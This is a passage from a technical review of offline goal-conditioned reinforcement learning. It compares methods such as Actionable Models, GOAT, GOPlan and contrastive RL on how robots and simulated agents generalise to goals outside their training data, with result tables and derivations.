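Goal chaining adds such examples by pairing a trajectory with a random goal from the dataset. It is unknown whether the end of the trajectory leads to that goal, so the method labels the final step with the network's current estimate, Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, g). In the block example, the second episode gives "holding the block" a high value for the goal "block in fixture". That value becomes the label at the end of the first episode, and bootstrapping carries it back to the start. The two episodes don't have to share an exact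 state, because the network can generalize between similar ones.

If no second episode exists, no observed reward supports the label. The final step's estimate is its own target, so any number satisfies the equation, including the network's initial output. Chebotar and colleagues argue that the penalty still lowers the value, because it lowers the values of other actions in the same state. This relies on the network generalizing from the penalised actions to the recorded one, and they do not prove that it will.

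### Results in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, the team combined data from four tasks: picking and placing a block, stacking, placing an object in a fixture, and grasping food items. A separate expert policy for each task had succeeded more than 90% of the time. The single goal-conditioned policy often did worse than the experts, but it beat imitation of the recorded actions on all four tasks.

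Q-learning with relabeling and no penalty learned none of the tasks. When random goals with a reward of 0 were added, it learned only the simplest task, block pick-and-place, and did worse on it than imitation. Chebotar and colleagues explain that a random goal may come from an entirely different scene, so learning that the current action will not lead there does little to help the robot judge which of two similar grasps is better.

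Actionable Models tested three skills on real robots, with 50 trials each. In instance grasping, the robot had to pick the object in the goal image from up to eight on the table. In rearrangement, it had to move one or two objects to within 5 cm of their pictured positions. In container placing, it had to put an object into a container such as a plate. Container placing had the lowest success rate, at 66%. Without the penalty, the success rate was 0% on every skill.

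Without goal chaining, the success rate for container placing fell from 66% to 8%. To isolate the cause in simulation, the team split each fixture-placing trajectory into a grasping part and a placing part, then shuffled the parts. The robot still learned the whole task with chaining, but its performance dropped sharply when chaining was removed.

The trained network was also a useful starting point for learning from ordinary task rewards. With fewer than 10,000 further episodes, pre-training raised success at grasping a box from 0% to 27%, a banana from 4% to 20%, and a milk carton from 1% to 20%. These runs used a reward for each task, so they are not evidence about new goals.

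### Were the test goals in the dataset?

The exact goal images for the real robots were not in the dataset. Before each trial, the team put the objects in the goal arrangement, photographed the scene, then moved the objects to random starting positions. But the arrangements were similar to those produced by the training tasks, and the arm was in the picture, as it usually is in relabeled images. Most of these tests are therefore closer to new samples from the training distribution of goals than to goals outside it. Yang and colleagues likewise describe this work as focused on reaching goals in the dataset.

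Chebotar and colleagues also showed the robot handling silverware, a towel and a rubber cord. None of these appeared in training, so goal images of them are better candidates for out-of-support goals. On this basis, Hausman and Chebotar (2021) claim in *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that the model generalizes to new objects and visual goals. The evidence is a set of example behaviours without a success rate, so it shows that the robot can sometimes succeed but not how often. The paper also lists as a limitation that the goal image must match the current scene, so a photograph taken at another table cannot serve as a goal.

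### Unseen actions and unseen goals

Penalizing the values of unseen actions partly corrects the values of unreached goals. When goal chaining pairs a state with a goal that is unreachable from it in the data, the penalty removes most of the errors that would otherwise build up from taking the maximum over actions. But the penalty and goal chaining both draw their goals from the dataset. No term in the loss applies to a goal image unlike any in the dataset, so its value depends entirely on how the network generalizes.

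When an unseen action has a low value, the agent can fall back on a recorded action that is known to work, but for an unseen goal it has no such action. If the penalty lowers the values of all ten actions from 0.9 to 0.1, the agent still has to pick one of them, and the penalty gives it no more information about which one leads to the goal. Lower values help only an agent that can decline the goal or choose another. Pessimism can even hold an agent back, as Yang and colleagues found when a version of this method stayed within the region its training data covered.

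### Penalising goals instead of actions

Later work applied the penalty to goals directly. *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls a state and a goal "connected" if recorded steps link them, possibly across several trajectories, and "unconnected" otherwise. In its example, each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. The data contain a path from s₁ through s₂ to the goal, and a step from s₁ to s₃, where the record stops. If the network starts with a value of 0 for s₃, training never changes it. The route through s₃ then appears to have a value of −1, while the real route has a value of −2, so the agent goes to s₃.

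This error can occur without a maximum over untried actions. Ke and colleagues studied goal-conditioned implicit value learning (GCIVL), which learns V(s, g) from recorded steps only. Its expectile loss penalises estimates below the target more heavily than estimates above it. With a weight of 0.9, an estimate that is too low counts nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the value estimate towards the best recorded outcome without evaluating unseen actions.

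Their remedy lowers V(s, g) for random pairs of states and goals from the dataset. This would also lower the values of pairs that are connected only by combining trajectories, so they add a network whose outputs obey the triangle inequality. The estimated distance from s₁ to the goal then cannot exceed the distance from s₁ to s₂ plus the distance from s₂ to the goal. If each of these distances is 1, the estimate from s₁ to the goal cannot rise above 2, however strong the penalty. An unconnected pair has no such chain, so the penalty can still lower its value. The full method also uses a high-level policy that sets nearby subgoals.

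They tested it on *OGBench* (2025), a benchmark whose stated aim is for an agent to reach any state in a dataset from any other. The goals are therefore inside the goal support, and it is mainly the pairing of start and goal that is new. In the results below, goals are given as raw state vectors, not images. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) explains that the "navigate" and "play" datasets contain coherent, near-expert behaviour, while "stitch" requires the agent to combine pieces of different trajectories. The table gives success rates from Ke and colleagues, averaged over five goals and eight training runs.

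| Dataset | GCIVL | Best other earlier method | Ke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a large maze, navigate | 45% | 86% | 92% |
| Point in a large maze, stitch | 12% | 84% | 98% |
| Point in a giant maze, stitch | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze, stitch | 0% | 6% | 34% |
| One cube, play | 53% | 68% | 84% |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle, play | 6% | 95% | 13% |

The penalty explains only part of the large gain over GCIVL on the mazes. When Ke and colleagues removed the network that obeys the triangle inequality, success in the point mazes fell sharply, most of all on the stitch datasets. The agent also struggled on both kinds of giant maze when they set the penalty to zero and kept the rest. Too strong a penalty reduced success as well. On the puzzle, however, an earlier method that learns action values did far better.

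### Other sources of value error

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, traced some of the error to the network itself. In a maze, GCIVL gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. This error was much smaller when the same procedure trained a network that obeys the triangle inequality. They also designed a network that encodes the state and the goal separately and uses the distance between the two vectors as the length of the journey. Combined with subgoals and a term that smooths the values, it scored best on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets. These tests, too, used goals that the dataset covers, but they suggest that an ordinary network with no data about a goal may judge how reachable that goal is by how similar it looks to the current state.

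When outcomes are random, the asymmetric loss adds a separate error. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out that GCIVL favours high-value transitions without averaging over random outcomes. Suppose a dataset contains only attempts at the short route to the charging point, and 25% of them succeed. Even if the data include every breakdown, a weight of 0.9 gives the route a value of 0.75, three times the correct value of 0.25.

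Value errors affect some goals more than others, and an average score can hide the difference. In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), implicit value learning had an average success rate of 48% over five tasks in a large point maze. Its rates on the individual tasks were 100%, 94%, 44%, 3% and 0%.

One response is to choose training goals more carefully. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, argue that uniform sampling creates many unreachable combinations of state, action and goal, which make the policy worse. Chebotar and colleagues had suggested favouring goals with high Q-values for the same reason. But if the Q-values are inflated, that rule could favour the unreachable goals it is meant to avoid.

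Reducing overestimation doesn't necessarily make an agent much more successful. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) tested an adaptive correction on OGBench that cut a normalised measure of overestimation from 0.380 to 0.165 but raised success only from 49% to 51.5%. Stronger fixed corrections reduced overestimation but eventually lowered success. The paper mostly compares methods designed for a single reward function, so the result may not carry over to agents that receive goals as inputs. It is consistent with how those agents choose actions, however, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the choice unchanged. An agent can therefore badly overestimate its chances and still act well. Overestimation causes problems when it changes the order of the actions, or when someone uses the inflated value to decide whether a goal is feasible.

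## Training goals on half a circle, test goals on all of it

OGBench takes its test goals from states in the dataset. Yang and colleagues instead removed whole regions of goals from the training data and tested agents on goals in those regions. They conclude that an agent can generalize to unseen goals by imitating the better actions in the data, and that pessimism makes it generalize less well. Their experiments are good evidence that one kind of imitation helps, but some of their results count against the claim about pessimism.

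### A point on a plane

In the simplest experiment, a point moves on a plane by up to 1 unit along each axis per step. The policy receives the point's position and the goal as raw coordinates. The training trajectories and goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all the way around that circle and a second one of radius 20.

The best action for any goal on the plane is the displacement g − s, capped here at 1 along each axis. From the centre, an agent should therefore move by (1, 1) towards the goal (6, 8) and by (1, −1) towards (6, −8).

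However, the training data may not teach that rule. If an expert starts at the centre and every goal is above it, the expert never moves down. A network could then learn to move up by the size of the vertical gap, |g_y − s_y|, whatever its sign. This fits every expert step. But when the goal is (6, −8), moving up widens the gap, so the agent keeps moving up.

Yang and colleagues compared several ways of learning from such data:

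- Behavioural cloning copies the recorded action for the recorded goal.
- Relabeled imitation is the goal-conditioned supervised learning described earlier, which copies recorded actions but uses a later state as the goal.
- DDPG with relabeling, the algorithm behind the original robot-arm experiments, trains a policy to choose actions that a value network rates highly.
- Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty on the values of unseen actions to DDPG with relabeling. This version is close to Actionable Models but has no goal chaining.
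- WGCSL, a 2022 method, is relabeled imitation that gives more weight to actions with better estimated outcomes.
- GOAT, their own method, adds further weights to WGCSL.

The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs. In each cell, the first number is for the circle of radius 10 and the second for the circle of radius 20.

| Method | 10 expert trajectories | 10 noisy trajectories | 50 noisy trajectories |
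|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 67% / 45% | 29% / 6% | 57% / 10% |
| Relabeled imitation | 72% / 3% | 66% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| DDPG with relabeling | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 16% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |
| WGCSL | 82% / 40% | 94% / 53% | 96% / 81% |
| GOAT | 86% / 48% | 94% / 69% | 100% / 92% |

About half of the goals on the smaller circle are familiar, so an agent could score around 50% there without generalizing. With only ten trajectories, DDPG reached no goals, not even familiar ones. It overestimated the value of actions missing from the data and followed odd paths. This failure reflects a loss of skill and has little to do with the novelty of the goals.

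When trained on expert data, the conservative agent stayed in the upper half of the plane even when the goal was in the lower half. This looks more like pursuit of the wrong goal, although the team measured only success and return, not where the failed paths ended. The agent's 39% success rate is also lower than it would have been if the agent had reached every goal in the familiar half, so it must have missed some familiar goals too.

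Noise in the data hurt behavioural cloning but helped WGCSL, probably because of relabeling. If a noisy agent steps down by accident while pursuing a goal above it, behavioural cloning copies the mistake. Relabeling turns the same step into a correct example of how to reach a lower point. Such examples also rule out the faulty |g_y − s_y| rule. In a further test, adding a few trajectories in the lower half of the circle raised success rates.

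### A bound on the loss from new goals

To explain these results, Yang and colleagues adapted a theorem from supervised learning. It compares the trained policy π with an ideal expert π_E on test pairs, each made up of a starting state and a goal. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expert's average return exceeds the policy's by no more than:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat\varepsilon(\hat\pi_E,\pi)+\varepsilon(\hat\pi_E,\pi_E)+d(\mathcal T,\mathcal S)+\sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}\right]$$

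R_max is the largest reward for a single step. The four terms in the brackets suggest different ways to improve the policy:

- The imitation error, ε̂(π̂_E, π), measures how far the policy's actions differ from those of a stand-in expert π̂_E on the training data. More accurate imitation reduces it.
- The expert gap, ε(π̂_E, π_E), measures how far the stand-in differs from the ideal expert. Nobody has the ideal expert's actions, so the method builds a stand-in by giving more weight to the better recorded actions.
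- The distribution shift, d(T, S), compares the state-goal pairs in testing with those in training. It is twice the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of pairs, so it ranges from 0 to 2.
- The sampling term shrinks as the number of training examples, m, grows. |Π| is the number of policies that the network could represent, which the theorem assumes is finite. Relabeling increases m, though relabeled copies of one trajectory are not independent examples, so the true benefit is smaller than the formula implies.

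The proof assumes that the expert's rule stays the same on new pairs. This holds for "move by g − s", which is correct everywhere on the plane. The assumption guarantees that a correct rule exists, but not that the network will learn it from the training data. In the |g_y − s_y| example, the expert's rule stays the same, but the network learns a different rule that matches it on every training step.

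The bound is also very loose for goals that never appear in training. If the training and test pairs do not overlap, the distribution shift takes its maximum value of 2. In the robot experiments γ is 0.98, so the factor in front of the brackets is 5,000 and the bound is at least 10,000, while the largest possible return is 50. The theorem can therefore guide the design of an algorithm, but it can't explain why an agent succeeds on such goals.

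### Giving more weight to rare pairs

The designer does not know which goals users will request, and so cannot minimise the distribution shift directly. Yang and colleagues instead consider the worst case, and prove that uniform training weights make that shift smallest if the test distribution cannot concentrate too heavily on a few pairs.

Suppose all state-goal pairs are divided into ten equally large groups, and a test can put at most half of its probability on any one group. If two groups each make up 1% of the training data, the worst test uses only those two, and the shift is 2 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.96. Reweighting the data so that all ten groups count equally raises the two groups' combined share of training to 20%, and the worst-case shift falls to 1.6. This requires weighting each pair in inverse proportion to its frequency, so a pair from a 1% group gets 20 times the weight of a pair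 from a 20% group.

If those two groups are missing from the data, however, the worst-case shift stays at 2 whatever the weights, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The argument therefore applies to rare pairs inside the training distribution, while the experiments mostly test pairs outside it. More weight on rare pairs may still help the network learn a rule that extends beyond the training distribution, but the theorem does not show this.

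### The three weights in GOAT

GOAT stands for Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL. It relabels the dataset and trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, multiplying each example's contribution by:

$$w(s,a,g)=u(s,g)\cdot\exp\big(\beta A(s,a,g)\big)\cdot\epsilon\big(A(s,a,g)\big)$$

The advantage A estimates how much better the recorded action turned out than the policy's usual behaviour. It equals r + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g), where s′ is the next state. With β = 2, a step with an advantage of 0.5 gets an exponential weight of about 2.7, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets about 0.37. The team capped this weight at 10.

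The data-selection weight ε further increases the weight of high-advantage steps relative to low-advantage ones. It is 1 for steps whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. The threshold rises during training until, in most tasks, only the top fifth of recent advantages are above it. If only one of the two steps in the example is above the threshold, the ratio between their weights grows from about 7 to about 150.

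This matters most when the data contain two good ways to reach a goal. An arm might go round an obstacle on the left in one trajectory and on the right in another, and a policy that averages the two will hit the obstacle. Removing the slightly worse route leaves the policy with one route to copy.

The uncertainty weight u substitutes for inverse frequency, which is hard to estimate when states have many dimensions. GOAT trains five value networks from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so u gives more weight to pairs on which the estimates differ. In a test on the two-dimensional plane, the estimates differed less for goals near points that the training trajectories had reached.

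The correction from u is small because u ranges from 0.5 to 1. It can at most double one pair's influence relative to another's, far less than the factor of 20 in the earlier example. The uncertainty weight may also work for a different reason. When the team ranked 10,000 relabeled examples by u, those with higher weights had larger imitation errors and goals further from the current state. GOAT therefore trains more on distant goals and on actions it has not yet learned to copy. Giving nearby goals more weight instead lowered WGCSL's success on new tasks from 62.1% to 59.5%.

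### A benchmark with 26 tasks

The larger test uses a simulated robot arm that reaches, pushes, lifts or slides, and a simulated hand that brings its fingertips together. The tasks fall into nine groups, each with its own dataset and one familiar task. The other 17 tasks are new. In one pushing group, the team kept only trajectories in which the box stayed on the right side of the table. The familiar task starts and ends on the right, and the new tasks put the start, the goal or both on the left.

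Only nine of the new tasks pair a familiar start with a new goal. In another four, the object starts somewhere new but the goal is familiar, and in the last four both are new. Even when only the goal is new, a box that moves to the left side passes through positions absent from the dataset, so a failure may come from the unfamiliar goal or from the unfamiliar states on the way to it.

The table gives average success rates over 200 random goals per task and five training runs. The last two columns, calculated from the results for individual tasks, cover only the six reaching, pushing and lifting groups. They compare each group's familiar task with the one task that changes only the goal. GoFAR is a 2022 method that also uses weighted imitation, but without relabeling. "Advantage-weighted imitation" is WGCSL without data selection.

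| Method | 9 familiar tasks | 17 new tasks | Familiar, six groups | New goal only, six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 90.3% | 67.9% | 97.5% | 82.8% |
| WGCSL | 88.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 78.9% |
| Advantage-weighted imitation | 88.5% | 53.1% | 95.8% | 63.6% |
| GoFAR | 83.3% | 40.5% | 90.1% | 43.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 68.7% | 46.5% | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| Behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% | 74.8% | 21.2% |
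| DDPG with relabeling | 44.6% | 23.7% | 64.3% | 44.9% |

Methods that score similarly on familiar tasks can differ widely on new ones. GOAT and advantage-weighted imitation differ by less than 2 percentage points on the nine familiar tasks and by almost 15 on the new ones. DDPG did poorly even though an online agent trained with DDPG and relabeling had collected the data. DDPG worked when the agent could try actions and correct its mistakes, but often failed when the agent had to learn from the recordings.

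GOAT's success also varied widely with the task. The arm reached goals on the untrained left side 99% of the time. It lifted a box above the training heights in 71.9% of attempts, but slid a puck beyond the training distance in only 29%. Sliding is hard even within the training distance, where GOAT succeeded 76.9% of the time.

All of these goals are positions given directly as numbers, and the networks have no separately trained goal encoder. The benchmark therefore gives direct evidence about goals outside the training region, but little about goals given as images or sentences, where an encoder may map two different goals to the same representation before they reach the policy. Yang and colleagues leave goal embeddings, among other topics, to future work.

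### What improved performance on new tasks

To find out what each part of GOAT contributes, the team started from behavioural cloning and added the parts one at a time. Average success on the 17 new tasks rose as follows:

| Parts included | New-task success |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 21.7% |
| + relabeling | 28.8% |
| + advantage weight | 53.1% |
| + data selection | 62.1% |
| + averaging several value networks | 63.4% |
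| + uncertainty weight | 67.9% |
| + asymmetric value loss | 70.9% |

The advantage weight adds 24.3 points, just under half of the total improvement. Its purpose is to avoid copying bad actions, which has no special connection to new goals. The uncertainty weight, which the argument about rare pairs was meant to justify, adds 4.5 points. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because the team chose the strength of this weight separately for each group of tasks. They acknowledge that the best setting varied from task to task and call for a method that needs less tuning.

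The number of value networks also affected GOAT's score on new tasks, which was 64.0% with two networks, 67.9% with five and 65.3% with seven. Its score on familiar tasks barely changed. Random network distillation, another way of estimating uncertainty, gave 66.0%, so disagreement between value networks is not the only useful training weight.

A less prominent design choice, the type of value network, had a larger effect. GOAT's value networks evaluate the action that the current policy would take. When the team replaced them with networks that estimate a state's value without considering an action, success on new tasks fell from 67.9% to 51.4%, while success on familiar tasks fell only from 90.3% to 87.8%. For the hand, however, the replacement networks gave the best results when combined with a different weighting function. The team attributes this to the greater difficulty of learning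 action values in a space with many dimensions.

Training on offline data can also help an agent learn new goals later. Agents trained only on the right side of the table then practised with goals on both sides. The agent first trained with GOAT learned fastest. The one first trained with relabeled imitation learned about as slowly as an untrained agent, probably because it had no trained value network to build on.

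### Does pessimism hinder generalization?

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that, beyond some point, greater caution makes an agent worse at new goals. Conservative Q-learning did badly on the circle when it had only expert data. On the larger circle, none of the five penalty strengths they tried raised its success with expert data above 9%. They also tested a method that trains several value networks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the average estimate. Raising that multiple from 5 to 7 increased success on familiar tasks from 68.5% to 69.9% but reduced success on new tasks from 43.1% to 39.4%.

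A strong penalty can be harmful, but in the most direct comparison, having none was worse. In these experiments, conservative Q-learning with a penalty of zero is the same algorithm as DDPG with relabeling. Adding the penalty nearly doubled success on new tasks, from 23.7% to 46.5%. It also helped on the circle. With ten noisy trajectories, DDPG reached no goals, while the conservative agent reached 52% on the smaller circle and 16% on the larger one.

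Weighted imitation does not always generalize better either. On average, conservative Q-learning kept about 68% of its familiar-task success on new tasks, while GoFAR kept about 49%. These ratios can mislead, because conservative Q-learning hardly learned the sliding and hand tasks. But in the six groups where it did learn the familiar tasks, its success fell from 92.2% to 69.3% when only the goal changed. GoFAR fell further, from 90.1% to 43.5%, as did advantage-weighted imitation with relabeling, from 95.8% to 63.6%. WGCSL and GOAT did better than conservative Q-learning, so the details of the imitation method matter a great deal.

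The team suspects that the lack of relabeling hurt GoFAR. Adding relabeling greatly raised its success on new tasks but did not improve its overall performance. On the hand tasks, relabeling made a version of GoFAR worse. The gap between GoFAR and GOAT therefore comes partly from a difference in training goals. Neither method uses the kind of pessimism that Yang and colleagues criticise.

GOAT is itself pessimistic in some respects. It copies only recorded actions, and the team describes it as optimistic about goals but pessimistic about actions. The final step in the ablation adds more pessimism by using the expectile loss from the previous section with the opposite setting, so that estimates above the target count more heavily than estimates below it. This raised success on new tasks by 3 points, but adding the conservative Q-learning penalty to WGCSL did not help.

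The way the policy learns may explain more than pessimism does. At test time, both conservative Q-learning and GOAT choose actions with a policy network trained on familiar goals. Neither uses a value network at that stage, so a low value for an unseen goal cannot stop the agent from pursuing it. Imitation gives the policy network an exact action to reproduce, such as a displacement of (1, 0.4), which may make the simple rule g − s easier to learn. Conservative Q-learning only pushes the policy towards actions that the value network rates more highly, so the policy picks up any error in how those ratings vary with the action.

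*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) draws attention to this distinction, citing a 2024 study that separates three possible sources of failure: the value estimates, the method that turns them into a policy, and the policy's ability to generalize. According to that study, the choice of that method and the policy's behaviour in test states can both substantially limit performance. Conservative Q-learning and WGCSL differ in how they estimate values and in how they train the policy, so pessimism alone cannot be assumed to explain the gap between them. A fair test of pessimism would keep the policy-training method fixed and vary only the penalty.

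### Planning with learned models, and later doubts about uniform weights

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) came closest to a replication in *GOPlan*, which shares an author with the GOAT study. They reused four of the benchmark's groups, two for pushing and two for lifting. They reasoned that a movement affects a box the same way whatever the goal. A network that predicts the next state from the current state and action can therefore be useful for any goal.

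GOPlan first trains a policy by weighted imitation, along with several such prediction networks. It then simulates trajectories towards goals from the dataset, including goals that the original trajectory never reached. If a simulated trajectory reaches its goal and the networks' predictions agree at each step, GOPlan adds it to the training data. If it misses its goal but the predictions still agree, GOPlan relabels it with a goal it did reach. GOPlan discards simulated trajectories towards another trajectory's goal if the predictions disagree too much.

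Disagreement thus has opposite effects in the two methods. GOAT gives more weight to real examples on which its value networks disagree, because they may cover rare situations. GOPlan rejects imagined examples on which its prediction networks disagree, because they may be false. (Other methods use uncertainty to refuse a goal altogether.)

A version of GOPlan also plans during the test. It samples several actions, predicts what would follow each one, and favours those that lead to the goal. It outperformed WGCSL by nearly 20% on average in the four groups, and its results varied less than GOAT's between familiar and new tasks. But planning at every step is slower. On the same graphics card, a planning agent chose about 30 actions per second, compared with 500 for a policy trained beforehand on imagined trajectories. The prediction networks must also extrapolate when a box enters a part of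 the table that the data never covered, so planning reduces the agent's dependence on familiar goals more than its dependence on familiar states.

More recent work raises a problem for the theorem about uniform weights. Yang and Pajarinen object that uniform sampling creates unreachable combinations, and that covering every combination of state, action and goal would take an impossibly large dataset. Ke and colleagues found a similar problem in a large point maze where each test's start and goal lay on the same recorded trajectory. Before they added their penalty, the agent did best when every training goal came from the same trajectory as its state, and worse as they mixed in goals from elsewhere. GOAT largely avoids this problem because it reweights relabeled pairs, in which the recorded trajectory did reach the goal, but for the same reason it never approaches the uniform distribution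 in its theorem.

Ke and colleagues' penalty worked, which is also evidence against a blanket claim that pessimism hurts, though their goals were all states in the dataset. *Dual Advantage Fields* adds that the method depends on correctly identifying or regularizing the unreachable pairs. This is harder for an out-of-support goal, because if the data contain no route to it, the goal may be impossible to reach or nobody may have recorded a way to reach it. Kang and colleagues traced some of the value network's errors to its structure, which neither GOAT's weights nor a stronger penalty changes.

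## Contrastive goal encoders: what the training objective leaves undetermined

Every method in the half-circle experiment received its goals as raw coordinates. Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a separate goal encoder, without a reward signal or bootstrapping. Its objective determines the ideal score for each goal in the goal support but does not constrain the score of any other goal. Even inside the support, the encoder may not learn enough to distinguish similar goals.

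### Reached goals and random goals

Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching pairs of inputs a high score and mismatched pairs a low one. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) pairs a state s and an action a with a goal g. A positive goal is a state that the agent reached later in the same trajectory. States reached sooner are more likely to be chosen. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the next state has a 10% chance, the one after it 9%, and so on. A negative goal is a state reached after a randomly chosen point in the data, usually in another trajectory.

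One encoder, φ, turns the state and action into a vector. A second encoder, ψ, turns the goal into a vector of the same length. The score is their inner product, f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)·ψ(g), and training adjusts both encoders to maximise

$$\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,g^{+})\big)+\log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^{-}))\big)$$

Here g⁺ is a positive goal, g⁻ is a negative one, and σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts a score into a probability. The two encoders together form the critic, which classifies goals as positive or negative. It learns from recorded outcomes instead of its own estimates, so errors cannot build up through repeated maximisation as they do in Q-learning.

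The policy is a third network that receives the state and the raw goal, not ψ(g). Training shifts it towards actions with higher scores, using random states from the replay buffer as goals. Neither the critic nor the policy therefore trains on a commanded goal that the agent never reaches, such as cell 6 in the earlier corridor, even if the agent keeps receiving it as a command. Hindsight experience replay at least stores such a goal with a reward of 0.

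### The ideal score is a ratio

For a given state, action and goal, let p(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as the positive goal, and p(g) the probability of drawing it as the negative one. This combination contributes the following amount to the average objective:

$$p(g\mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives σ(f) = p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)). Solving for f gives the ideal score:

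$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

If g makes up 10% of the futures that follow one action and 2% of random goals, the action's ideal score f* is log 5, or about 1.61. If g makes up 5% of the futures that follow another action, that action's ideal score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The difference is log 2 whatever the value of p(g), the share of random goals that are g, so the policy can rank actions without knowing how common the goal is. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that e^(f*) equals the action's value divided by p(g) when the reward is proportional to the probability of being at the goal on the next step.

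That value measures how often action a has led to g across all the goals the agent has pursued, which can be much less often than if the agent were trying to reach g. The team's convergence proof needs an extra step that discards some training examples.

The score is also a poor way to compare goals. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of reaching each of two goals, and the first makes up 1% of random goals while the second makes up 0.01%. The first goal's score is 0 and the second's is about 4.6. The rarer goal scores higher even though the agent is no more likely to reach it, so a high score does not show that a goal is feasible.

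Many later agents use a different loss, InfoNCE, in which the critic must pick the one positive goal out of a batch. Adding any number c(s, a) to all the scores for one state and action leaves this loss unchanged, because the number cancels. But c can differ between actions, so the loss alone does not determine which action is best. A common remedy is to penalise the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores. For the ideal ratio, that sum is about the same for every state and action, so the penalty pushes c towards a constant. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this penalty necessary for control. In the reverse version of InfoNCE, the critic must pick the right state and action for each goal. The free term then depends only on the goal, so it cannot change the ranking of actions.

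### Goals with zero probability

Since p(g) is the average of p(g | s, a) over the training data, a goal with p(g) = 0 also has p(g | s, a) = 0. Its contribution to the objective is then 0 × log σ(f) + 0 × log(1 − σ(f)), which is 0 for every score f. The ideal ratio, p(g | s, a) / p(g), becomes 0/0.

If a familiar goal never follows a particular action, with p(g | s, a) = 0 but p(g) = 0.02, its contribution is 0.02 × log(1 − σ(f)), which keeps rising as the score falls. Training therefore gives low scores to familiar goals that are out of reach, much as Ke and colleagues' penalty does for unconnected pairs, but it doesn't push down the scores of unfamiliar goals in this way.

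The embedding of an unfamiliar goal depends on how the encoder generalises from its training goals. If the network is smooth, nearby training goals constrain the embedding somewhat. Farther away, the architecture matters more. Many networks use ReLU units, which make them piecewise linear, so if a goal moves outward along a straight line, its embedding eventually does too. The critic then prefers the same action for nearly all distant goals in that direction. This action is probably right in an open room, but in a maze the route to a distant goal may begin by leading away from it.

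An ordinary contrastive agent's policy receives the raw goal, so the agent does not use the goal encoder ψ when it acts. Its behaviour on an unfamiliar goal depends on how the policy network generalises. The encoder affects that behaviour only indirectly, through the scores used to train the policy on other goals.

This generalisation can work. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2025 study, *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, in which agents with one commanded goal explored in a directed way before they had ever reached it, when it could not yet have been a positive example. But the agents could keep exploring and eventually add the goal to their training data, so this is not evidence that an agent that has finished training will reach a goal it has never trained on.

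Network depth also affects what contrastive agents learn. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) claims in its title that greater depth "can enable new goal-reaching capabilities". *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gave the critic a sequence of three actions instead of one, and trained the policy to output three at a time. In a difficult maze for a four-legged robot, a 2-layer network with this change matched a 16-layer network without it. On a humanoid task, the change helped or made no difference at every depth tested. These experiments used each task's usual goals, so they do not show which architecture would give better embeddings for unseen goals.

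### Recognising the level instead of the goal

Within the support, the objective fixes the ideal score, but an encoder can come close to that score while ignoring details that matter. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, the walls never move during a level. If training covers 1,000 equally common levels and negatives come from all of them, about 999 in 1,000 negatives show the wrong walls. An encoder that stores only the wall layout can reject nearly all of them.

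The layout alone adds log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the ideal score of every goal in the current level. An action that doubles the chance of reaching a particular arrangement of boxes adds log 2, or about 0.69. The policy's choice of action depends on the smaller term, because the layout is the same whichever action it takes. If the encoder learns mainly the layout, it gives nearly the same embedding to two goals with the boxes in different places, which is goal aliasing within the goal support.

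Drawing the negatives from the same level removes the 6.9, because every candidate then has the same walls. Korniak and colleagues list *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025), which studies Sokoban and the Rubik's Cube, among the methods that reduce reliance on static features of a trajectory.

Their measurements suggest that a critic can do much of its task without using the action. They tested how often the critic scored the true future highest in a batch, using an OGBench dataset in which a robot arm moves a cube with noisy movements. Adding one action to the critic's input raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over the state alone, and adding a sequence of 30 actions raised it by about 9.5.

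Better accuracy did not always produce a better policy. Success peaked at about 72% with five actions and fell almost to zero with 30. When the team distilled the 30-action critic into a five-action one and trained a policy from that, success recovered to about 50%. The 30-action critic evidently contained useful information, but a policy that had to output 30 actions could not use it. The test goals were states like those in the dataset, so this limitation applies to familiar goals as well.

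### Complete and dimensional collapse

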